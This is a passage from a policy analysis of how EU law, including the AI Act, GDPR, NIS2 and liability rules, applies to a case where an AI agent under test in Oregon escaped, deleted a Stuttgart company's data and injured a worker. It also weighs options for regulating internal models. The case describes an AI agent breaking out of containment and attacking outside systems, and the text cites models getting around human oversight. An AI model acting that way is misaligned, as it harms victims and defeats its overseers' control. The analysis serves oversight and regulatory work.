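| Cyberattack directive | Germany has jurisdiction, but probably nobody had the necessary intent |
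| NIS2 | The company must report if it is large enough; the developer may have breached its security duty if it counts as a cloud provider |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker of any exploited software may have to report the flaw |
| Product Liability Directive | Neither the company nor the worker can claim |
| Dual-Use Regulation | Doesn't apply, because nothing left the Union as an export |
| Digital Services Act | Applies only if the stolen files appear on a hosting site |
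| Whistleblower Directive | Little practical help to the developer's American staff |
| Energy Efficiency Directive | Doesn't apply to a data centre in Oregon |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Not yet law |

The clearest duties fall on the victim. Under the GDPR, the company has 72 hours to tell its data-protection authority about the stolen staff records, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the company's security was poor, it could face a fine or claims from its employees. NIS2 also covers machinery manufacturing, so if the company has at least 50 staff, it must normally send the German cybersecurity agency an early warning within 24 hours. The GDPR also places duties on a "controller", whoever decides why and how to process data, but the developer could tell the data-protection authority that it wasn't the controller because it never decided to collect the records.

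Neither the company nor the injured worker can recover under the product liability directive. The company has no claim because it isn't a natural person and its production data were used professionally. The worker is a natural person, but the developer can prove that it never marketed the model or used it in the Union. His position, though not the company's, would be better if the developer's Paris staff had already been using the same agent for their work, because the developer would then probably have put it into service. German statutory accident insurance would pay for his treatment in either case.

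That leaves ordinary German tort law, which the directive doesn't displace. The EU's Rome II Regulation normally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, and German courts can hear a claim about a wrong that took effect in Germany. Section 823 of the German Civil Code requires anyone who negligently damages someone else's property to pay compensation. The claim doesn't require a sale, and it can rest on the developer's own carelessness, so a court doesn't have to decide whether an AI agent can be at fault.

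The company would have to show that a careful laboratory would have isolated the agent better. As evidence, it could cite the Code of Practice and the changes other developers made after the incidents of 2026. It would also have to show a kind of damage that the law covers. Some German courts have treated the deletion of data as damage to the disk that held it, which helps the company if it owned the disk but less if it rented cloud storage. Lost production that follows from such damage is normally recoverable. If the agent had only blocked the network for a week without altering anything, the loss would be harder to recover.

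Proof may be the biggest obstacle, because the logs are in Oregon. The new German disclosure rules apply to product-liability claims, not to this one, and A&O Shearman describes the ordinary rules of civil procedure as allowing disclosure only in specific cases. But a US federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, lets American courts order a company in their district to hand over evidence for foreign proceedings. Applying to a court in Oregon might therefore be the Stuttgart company's best way to get evidence about the test.

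## What would it take to extend the Act to training and internal use?

Neither the company in Stuttgart nor the AI Office could have known about the test in Oregon beforehand. To change that, the EU would have to apply the Act to some training, testing and internal use before a model reaches the market. The Commission could cover some internal use by reinterpreting the current text, but binding rules on training would need new legislation.

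| Option | Who decides | Likely time | What it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised GPAI Guidelines | The Commission | Months | Internal use by staff in the Union |
| Revised Code of Practice | The AI Office, outside experts and the companies that sign | About a year | Training and internal use anywhere, but only by signatories |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting time plus three to six months | More or fewer systemic-risk models, within the same scope |
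| Amendment of Articles 2 and 3 | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Eight months to more than three years | Whatever the EU treaties allow |

### New guidelines

The Commission published the GPAI Guidelines under Article 96(1), according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. Article 96 also lets the Commission update them without a vote in Parliament or the Council. The first version took about three months, from a consultation in April 2025 to publication in July.

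The example on internal use is the obvious passage to rewrite. It covers a model only if the model is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. For systemic-risk models, the Commission could drop both conditions and say that a developer places such a model on the market when it gives staff in the Union a system built on the model.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies already can't assume that a model they keep in-house stays outside the Act. It cites OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". New guidelines would give the Commission a better claim over such a model if OpenAI's European staff were using it for their work, but not if OpenAI had only tested it.

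The Commission would also have to say when internal use begins, which is hard when development and use overlap and no single day separates them. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, in which staff used several versions of the model while it was still in late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on".

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) suggests two kinds of test for deciding which internal uses to regulate. The first considers whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The second sets a threshold for the total computing power the company uses to run the model. The first test is more closely tied to risk but depends on what the company reports about itself. The second is easier to check, but it could cover a harmless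 model that summarises millions of documents and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

Guidelines could also narrow the research exclusion by giving examples. Apollo Research suggests several, including models that simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. But the Commission could equally decide that very large projects count as science, which would help large developers.

Guidelines can't bring all training under the Act, because they can't override its exclusion of pre-market development. It would also be hard to use them to cover a model that only staff in San Francisco use.

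### A revised Code of Practice

The Code can go further than the guidelines because companies choose whether to sign it. The AI Office organises the drafting, and independent experts write the text. The first Code took about ten months, from September 2024 to July 2025.

Kwon and Casper point out that the current Code gives the AI Office little detail about a model that stays inside the company. A signatory prepares its detailed report on a model when it places that model on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office mostly sees the signatory's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. A revised Code could require the detailed report before staff start using a model, wherever they work.

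A revised Code could also tighten the tests that companies apply to themselves. Signatories choose their own limits for acceptable risk, and they update a report when they have reason to think that changes have "materially undermined" its conclusions. Kwon and Casper warn that months of fine-tuning and new tools can transform a model even if its developer considers no single step material. The revised Code could require signatories to compare each version with the last one they fully evaluated, so that small changes are assessed together.

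But companies can refuse to sign a stricter version, so the AI Office has to keep the terms acceptable to the ones it most wants to cover.

### Moving the compute threshold

The Commission may amend the systemic-risk threshold and add benchmarks to keep up with the state of the art, as WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. It does this through a delegated act, which it adopts by itself under powers the Act gives it. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three. Under the EU treaties, delegated acts can change only the non-essential parts of a law, so the Commission can't use one to change the Act's scope.

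In the earlier example of a 90-day run, the model passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold on day 50. If the Commission halved the threshold, the model would pass it on day 25. The AI Office would hardly learn about the run any sooner, because the developer knows before the run starts that the model will pass either threshold. A lower threshold would mainly add smaller models to the systemic-risk class, and the heavier duties would still apply to their developers only as providers.

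The Commission can also use delegated acts to amend Annex XI, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. It could require providers to record how their staff used a model before releasing it, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. The AI Office could then examine past internal use, but only for models that reached the market.

### Amending Articles 2 and 3

To cover internal use and training securely, lawmakers would have to change the articles themselves. The necessary amendments are short.

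| Articles | Change | New coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2(1)(a), 3(3) and 3(11) | Let a developer "put into service" a model as well as a system | Internal use of models in the Union |
| 2(8) and 3(63) | End the exceptions for development once a systemic-risk model's large training run starts | Training and testing, if the developer also counts as a provider |
| 3(3) | Treat a company as a provider once it starts such a run | Training by companies that never release the model |

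Extending the Act to training and internal use would require definitions that cover systems the developer never releases. Kwon and Casper describe a bill in the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, and its main sanction is a ban on deploying a system that doesn't comply. A company that never released its system could therefore ignore the requests without being affected by the ban.

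Only the Commission can formally propose an amendment, although Parliament and the Council can ask it to. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The Omnibus took eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, but lawmakers were trying to beat an August deadline and were mostly giving companies more time.

The European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays AI rules amid ban on controversial nudifier tools*. The Omnibus left the rules on training and internal use unchanged. Arba Kokalari, one of its two lead negotiators, described it as "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The vote took place in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, so it is weak evidence of how Parliament would vote on internal models now.

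The Act's review clause, Article 112, provides later opportunities for reform. As adopted in 2024, it requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on the Act as a whole and propose amendments if necessary. If the Commission proposed an amendment on the day of the 2029 report, the new rules would enter into force around April 2030 if they took as long as the Omnibus, or December 2032 if they took as long as the original Act. The Commission can also propose amendments sooner, as it did with the Omnibus.

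### What California and New York require

California already has binding rules on internal use in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. SB 53 covers companies that train, or start to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, whether or not they sell it. The duties on internal use apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

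These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review their risk assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". They also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Kwon and Casper compared the Act with SB 53 in January 2026, before New York finalised the text, and found that the two had nearly identical provisions on internal use.

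| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
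| Registration | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, then every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | None |

Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer can argue that a few hundred researchers using a model are still only trying it out. Both require summaries but not the underlying test results, and neither gives the state a way to check the summaries. Kwon and Casper also note that a company could assess a model in January, change it every day in February and report nothing until the end of the quarter.

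Even so, a regulator that receives these summaries knows more about internal use than the AI Office does. The EU could easily copy the reporting duty, but California's trigger would work less well in Europe. Several of the largest developers are based in California, while a European rule for companies that train models in the Union would cover Mistral and few other large developers.

### What people have proposed

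Researchers have made the more detailed proposals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has designed what it presents as a common reporting standard for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that a developer write a report whenever it deploys a "substantially more capable or riskier model" internally, arguing that the deployment is safe. The report could usually cover just the most capable or riskiest internal model. The developer would share information on threats from its own staff with regulators in confidence.

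Because California and New York already require regular summaries, large developers could send much the same document to Brussels. The IAPS standard is therefore the easiest of these proposals to add to a revised Code, and adding it doesn't require amending the Act.

In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, also for IAPS, Acharya and Delaney emphasise theft and sabotage as well as accidents. They argue that the industry's security is probably too weak to protect internal models from states and other sophisticated attackers. If they are right, the EU should extend Article 55's cybersecurity duty first, because good security, unlike a full risk assessment, is useful before anyone knows what a new model can do.

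*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Stix and colleagues, warns of a "narrowing window for effective policy intervention", according to the summary in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*. The report's recommendations are a "first prototype for a framework" for companies and governments, so lawmakers would still have to turn them into legal articles. Charlotte Stix now sits on the Act's scientific panel, as does Michèle Finck, who has criticised the research exemptions.

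The panel's special meeting on 9 October also covered recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their own successors), but the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page gives no recommendation on the Act's scope. The panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office an alert about a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert must include the provider's contact details, so the process suits a model on sale better than one whose developer denies being a provider.

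Civil-society groups have concentrated on the powers the Commission already holds. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a group of researchers and organisations asked the Commission just before August to use those powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations, wanted it to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. That advice is sound for models like OpenAI's Sol, but firmer enforcement doesn't help with a model the Act excludes.

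El Cronista's *UN* reports that at an event alongside the UN General Assembly in September, a coalition of scientists, legislators and campaigners went further and called for independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms. Two days earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had told the Security Council that no state or company could manage the risks alone. They backed international safeguards, which is much less specific than asking the EU to regulate their internal models.

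*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October dispute in Parliament over whether to revive plans for an AI liability law. Such a law might help a victim like the Stuttgart company recover its losses, but it wouldn't make the AI Office aware of a dangerous model before an accident.

### The legal basis for regulating unsold models

The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to make the internal market work. In *Tobacco Advertising* (2000), the Court of Justice held that the EU has no general power to regulate the internal market, and it annulled a broad advertising ban because much of it did not remove trade barriers or significant distortions of competition. A developer could make the same objection to rules for a model that nobody sells.

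But the EU has already used Article 114 to regulate laboratories. Under its 2010 directive on animal experiments, researchers need authorisation for each project, including basic research that may never produce anything to sell. Lawmakers argued that differences between national rules could hinder trade in products developed through such experiments. In *Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2003), the Court accepted that a law with this legal basis can cover some situations with no actual link to trade between member states.

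These precedents make a good case for regulating internal models that help to build or run products sold in Europe. The case is weaker for a company that sells nothing. That case would be stronger if member states began to pass different laws for AI laboratories, because the EU can act to prevent likely trade barriers. The treaties also contain a fallback power, Article 352, but every member state's government must agree to use it.

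### Training outside the Union

The Act could impose a duty on everyone who trains a large model in the Union. This would be legally simple, but it would miss most frontier training, which happens elsewhere. Extending the duty to everyone who trains a large model anywhere in the world would cover companies with no connection to Europe, and the Commission could neither inspect them nor collect a fine from them.

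EU cosmetics law offers a middle course. It bans the sale of cosmetics tested on animals. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that the ban could apply to ingredients tested outside the Union if a company relied on the results to show that a product was safe enough for the European market. A similar AI rule would let a laboratory in Texas work as it likes but set conditions for selling its products in Europe.

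The analogy is closest when an internal model writes code, generates training data or checks safety for a model on sale. It is hard to extend to an internal model unrelated to the developer's European products.

### Research that moves or slows down

If the Act's duties depended on where staff work, developers could avoid them by withholding new models from staff in Paris, and Europe would lose research jobs and gain little safety. A rule based on European sales avoids this problem, because moving researchers to California doesn't change where the customers are. It gives developers a reason to leave the European market, but leaving would cost them far more than moving researchers.

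Delay is a more serious objection. If a developer had to wait two weeks for approval before using a new model, it would lose almost a quarter of the average two-month lead that METR found internal models have. It would lose much less if it could start as soon as it filed its report, and most developers already test their models before giving them to staff. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that strict rules could discourage useful experiments, so a sensible law would exempt short trials on isolated machines.

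Some supporters of regulation think companies will apply the strictest law everywhere, because training a separate model for each jurisdiction costs too much. El Cronista reports this argument from the September event. The argument is plausible for models on sale but not for internal use, since a developer can change which offices have access to a tool without retraining the model.

### Checking what happens inside a company

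The AI Office can learn about a public model by reading complaints, following independent research and trying the product itself, but an internal model produces no such evidence. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators can't demand information about a model until they show that the law covers it, which they can't show without that information.

The AI Office is also small. Soares reported in July that it had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The Office has had trouble getting the information it needs even about models it can clearly investigate. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the Office judged them insufficient.

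A duty to register large training runs would solve part of this problem, because the Office would at least know what to ask about. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power in the United States, where the government stations inspectors at the plants, and to medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. Both systems protect trade secrets. They also employ far more inspectors than the AI Office does, although the Office would have far fewer companies to supervise.

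Employees are another source of information. The Office runs a reporting tool for people who work with GPAI providers that lets them answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The tool would be more useful if the Act required companies to register internal models, because hiding one would then be a clear breach that a single employee could report.

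### A condition on access to the European market

The Commission can best influence foreign developers by threatening to cut off their access to the EU market, a threat noted in AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Kwon and Casper mention the possibility of restricting a company's external releases until it shows that its internal use complies.

An amendment could turn this into a rule. Any company that sells a systemic-risk model in the Union would owe four duties for each unreleased model above 10^25 FLOP that it uses to build, test or run its European products:

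- tell the AI Office within two weeks of starting the training run;
- protect the weights and isolate the model during tests;
- file a risk report before staff start using the model for their work, and update it every three months with the test results;
- report serious incidents by the deadlines in the Code.

The duties would apply wherever the company trains or uses the model. They would also cover other companies under the same ownership, so a developer couldn't avoid them by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary.

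Suppose a developer in Texas sells model A in Europe and trains model B, which it never intends to release. B will help its engineers build A's successor.

| Day | Event | What the AI Office learns under the present Act | What it would learn under the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B's training run starts | Probably nothing | The run exists (by day 14) |
| 90 | Training ends and testing starts | Probably nothing | How the developer isolates B, if the Office asks |
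| 100 | Engineers in Texas start using B | Probably nothing | B's capabilities and risks |
| 190 | B has been running experiments for three months | Probably nothing | New test results and changes to B |

If the developer has a worldwide turnover of 20 billion euros, the Commission could fine it up to 600 million for ignoring the rule. If it earns 4 billion of that in the Union, suspending its products there would cost it about 11 million euros a day, or 2 billion over six months. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. In this example, it would if the suspension lasted longer than about 55 days.

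The rule would fail completely against a company with no European sales, such as a laboratory that plans to release nothing before superintelligence, because it would have no revenue in the Union to lose. A company might also use a powerful model internally for a year before entering the European market. Lawmakers could require it to hand over its records on entry, but the riskiest period might be over by then.

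It would work poorly against a developer that values its research lead more than its European customers. If the developer thinks B will put it far ahead of its competitors, it could decide that keeping B secret is worth giving up 2 billion euros. The developer could also claim that B has nothing to do with its European products, and the AI Office would need internal records to prove otherwise.

The Commission might hesitate to carry out its threat. Suspending a widely used model would disrupt the European hospitals, banks and software companies that depend on it, and would not affect open weights already downloaded. It could also start a trade dispute. When the Commission announced a €890 million fine for Google in July, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. A developer that expects the US government to defend it has less reason to take the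 threat of suspension seriously.

In the Stuttgart case, the amendment would have covered the Oregon developer if it was using the new model to build or run its European products. The AI Office would have known about the model and could have asked how the developer isolated it during tests. Someone might still have misconfigured the test environment, in which case the worker would still have been injured. But the developer would have had five days to report the break-in, and the Commission could have fined it for poor containment without proving that an escaped agent counts as a product on the market.
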